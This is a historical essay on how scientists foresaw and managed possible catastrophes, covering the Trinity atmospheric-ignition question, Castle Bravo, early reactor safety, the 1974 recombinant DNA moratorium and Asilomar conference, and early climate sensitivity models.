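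Experiments before Trinity tested only one side of the comparison, the energy lost. Wiescher describes secret work at the University of Notre Dame that helped to confirm Compton's estimates of it. Nitrogen fusion could not be measured until an accelerator started up at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1952, ten years after Teller's question and seven after Trinity. Experiments there showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody directly told the experimenters why these numbers were wanted, because of security rules.

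Teller and Bethe disagreed about how much this gap mattered. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make its risk look small compared with Trinity's. Bethe denied that anyone had extrapolated very far. He argued that the nuclei in heated air would have less energy than the particles physicists normally used in the laboratory, and that the theory had always held up at low energies. Its main weakness was that two nuclei might react unusually readily at some particular energy. Bethe said that even if this effect were as strong as possible, the reaction would still fall short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

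Bethe also had evidence from the stars, which contain all the common elements of air and water. If any of these elements reacted easily at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have used it up or would shine much more brightly. He admitted that astronomers' figures for temperatures inside stars came from theory, so he treated this only as supporting evidence. It was still valuable because it did not depend on anyone at Los Alamos having thought of every reaction.

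Bethe seems to have the stronger argument about the bombs of 1945. He also insisted that physicists repeat the analysis before testing any improved design. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances. They found that even an ocean with twenty times the actual share of deuterium would need a bomb of about 20 million megatons to set it off.

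### Who knew and who decided

Compton told an interviewer in 1959 that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to the interviewer, Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives these odds as three in a million, while Horgan quotes them as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe said that the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. He also told Horgan that Compton, the senior official who first heard about the danger, had never seen the calculations meant to rule it out, Bethe's own and a better one by Konopinski.

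Ord credits the physicists with taking the question seriously, but criticises the conditions in which they answered it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the checking wanted the bomb for their own country. He doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the check was good enough. He suggests that even under wartime secrecy, the project could have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead.

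In Germany, a related worry reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a fission reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Outsiders criticized the American work only after the war. In March 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected to plans for an underwater test, saying that the case for running even the slightest risk looked very weak to an outsider. He worried less about the sea exploding than about the public turning against science if it learned how flimsy the evidence had been.

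By the time of the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, the risk of igniting the atmosphere had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would happen. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected a short flash. When the light lasted for seconds, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Castle Bravo

Ord judges the reliability of such calculations by looking at one that failed. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded fifteen megatons. Ord says that Los Alamos had predicted five, while a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb gives the prediction as six.

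Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on energy from lithium-6 and assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, so they removed much, but not all, of the lithium-7. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and release another neutron. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout covered a much larger area than planned, and it sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

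Ord argues that with the whole world at stake, the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below one per cent. He doubts that it was, given that the same laboratory made such an error nine years later on a problem it had studied for much longer. Even if a calculation puts the risk at zero, some risk remains:

chance of disaster = chance the calculation is wrong × chance of disaster if it is wrong

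Odds like Compton's mean very little unless they include the chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the chance of such a mistake was one per cent, and that if there was one, the chance of the air igniting was one in a thousand. The risk would be one in 100,000, thirty times the figure Horgan quotes from Compton's interview.

This is a good argument against trusting a very small number. Castle Bravo is weaker evidence that the ignition calculation was unreliable, because the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, so leaving out a reaction made their answer too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit for the atmosphere. They counted every collision as a fusion, so an overlooked reaction between the same nuclei would probably have added little. At real bomb temperatures,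 the margin was also many times larger than needed to cover a threefold error in the yield. But an upper limit covers only the process that was modelled, and the three themselves raised the possibility of another kind of burning in their report. A second team would have been most useful for investigating that possibility.

### Reactor safety

The ignition calculation could not be fully tested until the explosion itself. Fermi's group in Chicago, which built the first reactor, could approach the danger in small steps and get evidence on whether its safety measures worked before anything went wrong.

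A reactor has to run with *k*, the multiplication factor, at almost exactly one. If *k* were 1.001 and each generation of neutrons took a thousandth of a second, the power would grow almost threefold every second, much too fast for anyone to control by hand. But about one neutron in 150 comes out late, by about ten seconds on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to roughly 0.07 seconds, so the same growth takes more than a minute. They slow the growth this much only if the chain reaction can't keep going without them, so *k* has to stay below about 1.007.

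Fermi controlled the reactor with rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs slow neutrons. On 2 December 1942 he had the last one pulled out a little at a time, waiting after each step for the neutron count to level off and comparing it with his prediction. That level rises tenfold as *k* goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and tenfold again by 0.999, so he could tell that the reactor was nearing the critical point well before it got there. In case he was wrong, one man stood ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and others waited above the reactor with a cadmium solution to pour over it. These precautions were needed because the reactor had no shielding and stood in the middle of a city.

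These precautions dealt with a danger the physicists understood, but the first full-size reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, had a problem they had not foreseen. In September 1944 it ran normally for some hours, gradually lost power until it stopped, and later recovered by itself. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that absorbs slow neutrons extremely well. It forms over several hours as another fission product decays, and then decays itself, which is why the reactor recovered. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power to make the effect obvious.

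The engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had provided more channels for uranium than the physicists thought necessary. Filling the extra channels raised *k* enough to make up for the neutrons lost to the xenon. The failure threatened the supply of plutonium more than anyone's safety, but the extra channels are a good example of how to prepare for an unknown problem. The engineers had included them in case the physicists were wrong, without predicting xenon poisoning.

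Spare capacity of this kind would not have helped if the calculation had shown that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists knew what kind of bomb they were building, so they could calculate the danger, which Szilard could not do in 1934, but they had much less time to act on the answer. In the summer of 1942 the army had not yet built the factories, and stopping would have been fairly cheap. By July 1945 the government had spent nearly two billion dollars, and only three weeks separated Trinity from Hiroshima. Stopping the American project would not have been enough anyway because, as Ord points out, a German test could have ignited the air just as easily. The Americans would have had to warn the Germans in the middle of a war and persuade them that the warning was not a trick.

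## Pausing and containing: recombinant DNA and the 1975 Asilomar conference

Molecular biologists in the early 1970s could stop work far more easily than the builders of the atomic bomb. They were not at war, their work required benches and enzymes rather than factories, and only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the experiments. They held off on some of those experiments from July 1974 to February 1975.

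The experiments joined DNA from different species. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A biologist takes plasmids out of bacteria and opens them with a restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. The biologist then cuts DNA from another species, such as a frog, with the same enzyme. In a test tube, some of the plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist puts these recombinant plasmids back into bacteria, and whenever a bacterium divides, both daughter cells receive a copy. As Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the foreign piece usually amounts to a gene or less in a cell with thousands of its own, so the cell was still a bacterium. But a single gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might be enough to make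 a harmless bacterium dangerous.

### Berg's experiment and Pollack's objection

Paul Berg at Stanford University was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and wanted to use it to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that would copy them in bulk. SV40 had already caused a scare because some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells, contained the virus. A survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine.

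In June 1971 Mertz described her plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg on 28 June to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he feared that a strain carrying tumour genes might escape and spread among people. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules for recombinant DNA research.

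Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz had not seriously considered the risk before, but she told Berg she would drop the project. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces her decision partly to earlier doubts about where genetic engineering might lead. Berg spent some months consulting other biologists. That autumn he postponed the experiment and asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on tumour viruses.

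About 100 scientists came to that meeting in January 1973, at the same Asilomar conference centre that hosted the famous 1975 conference. They reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any of them caused cancer in humans. Their laboratory habits were a more obvious problem. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

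Recombinant DNA does not appear in the published proceedings of the 1973 meeting, but the technique was quickly becoming easier. Berg's team had made the first recombinant molecule in 1972 with a series of unreliable enzymes. The same year Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated a restriction enzyme called EcoRI. Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends, which cling to the ends of any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford then used EcoRI to join two plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

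That summer John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Cohen and Boyer, without telling Berg, to put frog genes into *E. coli*. The geneticist Matthew Cobb, quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), says this experiment raised fears of new plagues and human genetic engineering. Berg began to get calls from biologists who wanted materials for what he regarded as horror experiments. He asked them about the hazards and found that they hadn't thought about them.

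### The moratorium of July 1974

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. He and six colleagues met for a single day in April 1974 and decided to call for a pause. In a letter to *Science* that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked biologists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- experiments that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, or that would combine resistances to useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature
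- experiments that would attach DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

Mertz's plan would have counted as an animal virus experiment. The committee wanted biologists to weigh carefully any experiments that, like Morrow's, put other animal DNA into bacteria, but it did not ask for a pause on them. Its members conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the NIH to set up a programme of experiments to measure the hazards and called for an international conference early in 1975.

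Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone seems to have kept to the moratorium. Szilard's friends had asked for something similar in 1939, and the French had turned them down. Berg's request had several advantages over theirs. It came from a committee of the National Academy, like Breit's successful scheme of 1940, and its eleven signers included Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method. It also had a foreseeable end, because the conference was only months away. Finally, it asked people to delay experiments rather than keep results secret, so nobody who complied lost credit for work already done.

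Competition continued during the pause. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique, arguing that a patent would help it control how people used the method and keep it safe. Yi finds little sign of such control in the commercial race that followed to clone the insulin gene, in which a San Francisco laboratory broke the new safety rules. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. These scientists apparently found it easier to accept a seven-month delay than to follow safety rules for years with money at stake.

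### The conference and its rules

The conference met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers restricted attendance to encourage frank discussion, and invited mainly people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA experiments, or who knew something useful about the hazards. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended.

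Technical talks took up most of the first three days, and the participants could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted whether or not there were any rules. On the last evening, a group of lawyers explained that the scientists might be personally liable if someone got hurt. According to Berg, this "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and in the morning the participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. Nearly all accepted it, but Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

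The agreed text, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, ended the pause for most experiments. It required biologists to build containment into the design of each experiment and to match the level of containment to the estimated risk. The statement set out four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Containment |
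|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
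| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that make something harmful | None considered adequate |

These classes were largely informed guesses, as the statement acknowledged. It ranked mammalian DNA as riskier than frog DNA because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. The participants expected to revise the list as they learned more.

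The main new idea was to use weakened bacteria. Walls and air filters work only if people use them properly, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is less dangerous even if someone spills it. Biologists could, for instance, make *E. coli* dependent on nutrients that are rare in nature, or sensitive to sunlight and to bile acids in the gut. They also wanted plasmids that could not move into other bacteria. Several participants used their free time at the conference to work out how to make such strains.

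The two kinds of containment reinforce each other because the chances multiply:

chance of an outbreak per experiment = chance of escape × chance the organism survives × chance it then causes disease

Suppose, with invented numbers, that bacteria escape in one experiment in a hundred, survive outside in one escape in a million, and cause disease in one of every ten cases where they survive. The chance of an outbreak is then one in a billion per experiment, so a million experiments would probably cause none. If the bacteria are a thousand times more likely to survive, the chance is one in a million per experiment, and a million experiments would cause one outbreak on average.

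Grace found that the weakened strains were hardier than their makers had thought, so they would have reduced a real danger by less than expected. The Asilomar statement had allowed for this possibility by calling for rigorous tests of weakened strains before biologists relied on them. The strains' hardiness did no harm because recombinant bacteria turned out to be very unlikely to cause disease.

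### From conference to binding rules

An NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the day after the conference ended, and the agency issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976. Anyone who wanted NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. The guidelines turned the four Asilomar levels into laboratory standards numbered P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was like an ordinary hospital laboratory where staff grow germs from patients. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

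The NIH also defined three grades of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, combined approved plasmids or viruses with K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which biologists had been growing since the 1920s. For EK2 and EK3, biologists had to weaken K-12 further and give the NIH committee data on how well it survived. The guidelines specified a P level and an EK level for each kind of experiment.

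The relaxation of the NIH's rules began in June 1977, when experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. By then several scientists who had called for the pause thought their original fears had been exaggerated. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some altogether. After that it amended the rules about every three months, nearly always to loosen them, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on research.

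### Testing a tumour virus in mice

The NIH also paid for the experiments that the 1974 letter had requested. One series used polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40. If polyoma DNA from a test tube could not infect mice, its natural hosts, less dangerous DNA would presumably be safer still. For one part of this work, Israel, Chan and colleagues tested the bare DNA without any bacteria, in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979).

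| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Intact DNA injected into mice | The average infective dose was 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms |
| Microgram quantities of DNA fed to mice | No infection |
| DNA cut once and injected into mice | About a fifth as infectious as intact DNA |
| Intact DNA injected into newborn hamsters | About 10 per cent developed tumours |
| The same amount of DNA, cut with EcoRI, injected into newborn hamsters | 50 per cent developed tumours |

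Polyoma's DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long, so even the smaller infective dose contains about 17 million copies of it. Whole virus particles were 10,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than the DNA at infecting mice. Feeding mice a microgram of the DNA, at least a thousand times the infective dose by injection, did not infect them. This result is the most reassuring because Pollack had worried about bacteria in the gut. But it doesn't fully resolve his concern, since a living bacterium might protect the DNA from digestion and keep making more of it.

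Cutting the DNA made it about five times less infectious in mice but five times more effective at causing tumours in hamsters, so low infectivity was not a reliable sign of low cancer risk. Scientists had injected the DNA into newborn animals, a much harsher exposure than any likely in a laboratory. The result was still relevant because anyone who joined pieces of tumour virus to a plasmid would be working with cut DNA.

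Other tests in the programme used weakened bacteria that carried the virus's DNA. Susan Wright, the historian who wrote *Molecular Politics*, argues that political calculation influenced the choice of tests. An opinion article in Grist presents her case and quotes the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them in the wrong direction politically. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the article, the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and the result never appeared in a major journal. The NIH still told the press in 1979 that the research was perfectly safe.

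If Wright is correct, the tests were weaker evidence of safety than the NIH suggested. The charge of concealment doesn't cover everything, since Israel and colleagues reported the hamster tumours caused by bare DNA in their paper's summary. The charge also matters less because the experiments were only one reason for the looser rules. The Falmouth meeting and the December 1978 revision both came before the paper's publication in March 1979. Talbot, who worked at the NIH, credits risk experiments with only part of the scientific support for the changes. Ordinary use provided stronger evidence, since by 1983 biologists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

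The 1974 letter called for a delay until biologists had better evaluated the dangers or found adequate ways to contain them. The conference lifted the moratorium because biologists had ways to contain the dangers, years before the first good measurements of them. This order was reasonable because strict rules allowed safer experiments to continue while the NIH collected evidence about the riskier ones.

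### Was the pause a mistake?

Grace wanted to know whether Asilomar was a precedent for work on distant risks from AI. One of her criteria was whether anyone had acted fifteen years or more ahead, and she found no sign that they had. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that the participants did not spend much time on dangers five or more years off, because they were busy with what they could already do. Berg remembered discussion of the long term, but about benefits. The conference looked little further ahead than the warning in its summary statement that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later. The statement asks for more research before anyone tries it.

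The lead times were correspondingly short. Pollack objected about one year before anyone made a recombinant molecule and about two years before anyone grew one in bacteria. The first binding rules came five years after his objection, so the technology was usable for about three years without them. The moratorium and the Asilomar statement covered roughly the last two of those years. Asilomar is therefore a good example of scientists responding quickly to a hazard in their own laboratories, but it offers very little evidence about how to prepare for a hazard decades away.

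The precautions are also hard to credit with preventing harm, since the dangers were "close to non-existent". Watson called the moratorium a silly emotional response. But people can be right to guard against something that probably won't happen. Suppose that in 1974 there was a one per cent chance that these experiments would cause an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, and that the precautions would halve that chance. They would then save 500 lives on average. A seven-month delay to new medicines also causes deaths, as do years of restrictions, so whether the precautions were justified depends on how likely an epidemic seemed at the time.

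Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Bernard Davis, a critic of the precautions, reasoned that a bacterium with added genes would lose out to its natural competitors, and biologists already knew that laboratory mutants tended to be weak. But they did not yet know how often DNA moves between species in nature. Assessing the risk required knowledge of infectious disease that most of the participants probably lacked, although the programme included the ecology of gut bacteria. The Falmouth meeting suggests that the organisers could have got much of the answer sooner by relying more on specialists in infection.

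Grace asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. She imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that strict procedures halve the chance. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would gain only about one extra month if the organism destroys civilisation as soon as it escapes. Containment can manage a moderate danger, or an extreme one that almost never escapes, but the conference's only stronger precaution was to ban an experiment. She also doubts that the scientists would have halted the whole field just because they shared a feeling that it was moderately risky, since they badly wanted to continue and many believed that nobody should restrict science.

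Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better laboratory safety among the conference's most important results. Many newcomers to the field had handled microbes in ways that shocked experienced microbiologists, and the rules forced them to learn better habits. A less welcome effect, according to Baltimore, was that worry about genetically engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural germs, which still make more effective weapons.

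The seven-month pause seems justified given the evidence available in 1974, because it was short, easy to reverse and delayed little research. The later delay is harder to defend. After the experts at Falmouth had agreed that K-12 was harmless, the NIH took another eighteen months to relax its rules. It spent much of that time consulting the public, as critics of Asilomar thought the scientists should have done from the start. The agency sent its proposals to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing.

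### Who had the right to decide

One such critic, the law professor Alex Capron, was among the lawyers who spoke on the conference's last evening. He told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes a sharper comment, that for the first time "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Later critics, among whom Yi includes the historian Benjamin Hurlbut, say the conference treated risk as a technical matter and left out its wider ethical and social side. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complains that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored commercial or hostile uses.

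The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. They did schedule a session on ethical and legal concerns, and one working group warned about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. But the lawyers made their greatest impression by talking about liability, and the final statement deals almost entirely with containment.

A possible defence of the narrower agenda is that it made agreement possible. The participants barely settled the technical questions in three and a half days, so they probably would not have settled eugenics or biological warfare as well. Grace notes that scientists later tried a similar process for stem cells, which apparently failed because the disputes were not scientific. This defence justifies limiting the topics better than it justifies limiting the participants, since outsiders could also have helped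 to discuss containment.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in the summer of 1976 the city's mayor, Al Vellucci, held a public hearing. A protester held a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", as Campos recalls in *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The council halted the riskier experiments for some months and appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA, but after listening to more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted their report in February 1977. A panel of ordinary citizens had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which supports the scientists' judgment but weakens the case for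 leaving the public out.

Critics also say the scientists regulated themselves to avoid legal regulation. Grace confirms that this was a strong motive. In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg, who had started the debate, spent much of his time fighting such proposals. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so private companies had no federal obligation to follow the guidelines, though most did so voluntarily.

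The scientists had a reasonable case for preferring guidelines to a law. The NIH could revise its rules four times a year as evidence came in, far more often than Congress could have amended a statute. Collingridge, who wanted decisions to be easy to correct, would presumably have approved. But the flexibility was useful because the danger turned out to be small. If the evidence had shown a serious danger, the NIH would have had to tighten the rules on scientists whose work it funded and on companies it had no power to control. MIRI judges that the conference plausibly did avert regulation, and leaves open whether that was good for society.

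In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and colleagues brought more than 300 people to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that Campos described three competing views of the 1975 conference: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good research, and an elite group's attempt to escape oversight. The record contains evidence for all three, though the charge of needless disruption depends most on hindsight.

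The organisers of the 2025 summit tried to correct the faults of the first meeting. As well as biologists, they invited social scientists, artists, regulators, business people and sixty "next-generation leaders". The agenda now included biological weapons, along with AI, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and synthetic cells, a field that has raised fears about mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The participants drafted statements called "entreaties", and the organisers required at least thirty named supporters to publish each one. In 1975 a much narrower group had agreed on laboratory rules in four days. Joff Silberg, a biologist at Rice University, said that some people at the 2025 summit were frustrated not to have got further, but he saw it as the first leg of a relay race.

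## Forecasting harm from known physics: early climate models

Every furnace and engine that burns coal, oil or gas releases carbon dioxide, so nobody could pause emissions the way biologists had paused some of their DNA experiments. Climate scientists could only calculate the warming in advance and then measure whether it occurred.

### From Arrhenius to Keeling

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius wrote *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896) to try to explain the ice ages. The ground gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb some of it on its way to space. No laboratory could yet measure this absorption well, so he used another scientist's readings of the infrared in moonlight. Moonlight crosses more air when the Moon is low, so he could estimate how much each gas absorbed by comparing readings from many nights. He then calculated by hand the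 balance between incoming and outgoing heat for each band of latitude and each season.

He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the ground by about 5°C near the equator and 6°C in the far north. He also noticed that each time the gas increased by the same ratio, the temperature rose by roughly the same amount. In modern notation,

warming = *S* × log₂(*C* ÷ *C*₀)

where *C*₀ is the starting concentration, *C* the later one, and *S* the climate sensitivity, meaning the eventual warming from a doubling. Going from 300 to 600 parts per million (ppm) therefore has the same effect as going from 600 to 1,200. The gas already absorbs nearly everything at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so each extra tonne does less than the one before.

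Scientists now estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 2.5 to 4°C. In *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) judge Arrhenius's method correct in every essential but consider him "more lucky than right" about the number. The moonlight readings he used missed the most important wavelengths for carbon dioxide, which made his answer too high, and he treated the whole atmosphere as one layer, which made it too low.

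Arrhenius was much further off on timing. His colleague Arvid Högbom had estimated that burning a year's coal added about a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air, and Arrhenius concluded that a doubling would take a thousand years. This assumed that coal use would never rise above its 1896 level. By 2025 the concentration had risen by about 45 per cent, which would have taken 450 years at Högbom's rate. Arrhenius also thought that slight warming would make Sweden more pleasant.

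Guy Callendar, a British engineer, took up the question again in the 1930s. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that burning fuel had added 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. He also compiled temperatures from about 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed. His land temperatures agree remarkably well with later analyses, according to *On increasing global temperatures* (2013). But he was probably wrong about the cause of the warming, because human influence did not rise above natural variability until the 1970s, according to Archer and Pierrehumbert in *The Sky is Rising!*. Callendar also assumed that emissions would stay constant, and he too thought some warming would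 do no harm.

One reason to doubt these forecasts was that the sea might absorb carbon dioxide as fast as people produced it. In 1958 Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, began continuous measurements of the gas on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from factories and forests. Its concentration rose from about 314 ppm that year to 334 ppm in 1979. That increase amounts to 42 billion tonnes of carbon, while fossil fuels had released 78 billion, so a little over half had stayed in the air.

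Keeling's data soon reached the White House. According to DeSmog (2024), he sat on a panel chaired by the oceanographer Roger Revelle. The panel wrote an appendix on carbon dioxide for the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), which Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* describes as the first official warning from scientists to policy-makers. The panel expected the carbon dioxide concentration to rise 14 to 30 per cent by 2000. Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) calls this estimate on target, although the actual rise it gives, 15.5 per cent, is close to the bottom of the range. The main report proposed special taxes on polluters, but Revelle's panel did not suggest burning less fuel, and the only remedy it discussed for carbon dioxide was scattering reflective particles over the oceans.

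### One column of air: the 1967 model

In the mid-1960s scientists still had no reliable figure for climate sensitivity. In 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller found that small changes in his assumptions changed the answer enormously, and he concluded that the whole carbon dioxide theory had become very questionable. Möller had calculated the heat balance of the ground alone. But if the ground gets much warmer than the air above it, rising air and evaporating water quickly carry the extra heat upwards. The ground and the lower atmosphere therefore warm together, by an amount that depends on how much heat escapes from the top of the atmosphere.

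Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at an American government laboratory, built this into a model of a single column of air that stood for the average of the whole planet. They published it as *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967). Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold at that temperature. The computer repeated four steps:

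1. Work out how much sunlight and infrared each layer of air absorbs and gives off, given its water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone, and warm or cool the layer accordingly.
2. Wherever the temperature falls by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, move heat upwards until it falls by exactly that much. This stands in for convection, the rising of warm air.
3. Reset the water vapour so that the relative humidity at each height stays at its present value. Warmer air therefore holds more vapour.
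4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the column loses as much heat to space as it gains from the Sun.

Manabe and Wetherald ran the model with the existing amount of carbon dioxide and again with twice as much. Mitchell (2015), in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, gives the resulting warming as 2.4°C, which Manabe and Wetherald rounded to "about 2C" in their abstract. When they kept the amount of water vapour fixed instead of the relative humidity, the warming was only 1.3°C.

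Water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas, so the first 1.3°C of warming puts more vapour into the air, which causes another 0.6°C, which adds more vapour again. The series 1.3 + 0.6 + 0.27 + … comes to 2.4, or

total warming = 1.3 ÷ (1 − *f*), with *f* ≈ 0.46

where *f* is the extra warming that each degree brings about. Other feedbacks, such as melting ice that uncovers darker ground, add to *f*. If ice added 0.1, the warming would rise by 0.5°C, to about 2.9°C. Without the vapour, the same ice would add only about 0.14°C. Much of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from this, because a small error in one feedback matters more when the others are already strong.

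Each element of Manabe's climate model had been used before. Arrhenius and Möller had both held relative humidity constant. Another physicist had included convection in 1931 but had only crude data on radiation, while Callendar had much better data but ignored convection. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, credit Manabe with being the first to combine all these elements properly. They also point out that cancelling errors helped his result. The model left out ice and changes in clouds, which would have raised its estimate of warming, but its mistakes about radiation made up for this.

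A better reason to trust the model is its prediction about the stratosphere, the layer above about 10 to 15 kilometres. Manabe and Wetherald found that extra carbon dioxide would cool the stratosphere while warming the air below, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both. Satellites and weather balloons later recorded this cooling, although ozone loss caused some of it.

With hindsight, anyone can check the 1967 figure on a pocket calculator. Carbon dioxide averaged about 322 ppm in 1967 and about 427 ppm in 2025:

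2.4 × log₂(427 ÷ 322) = 2.4 × 0.41 ≈ 1.0°C

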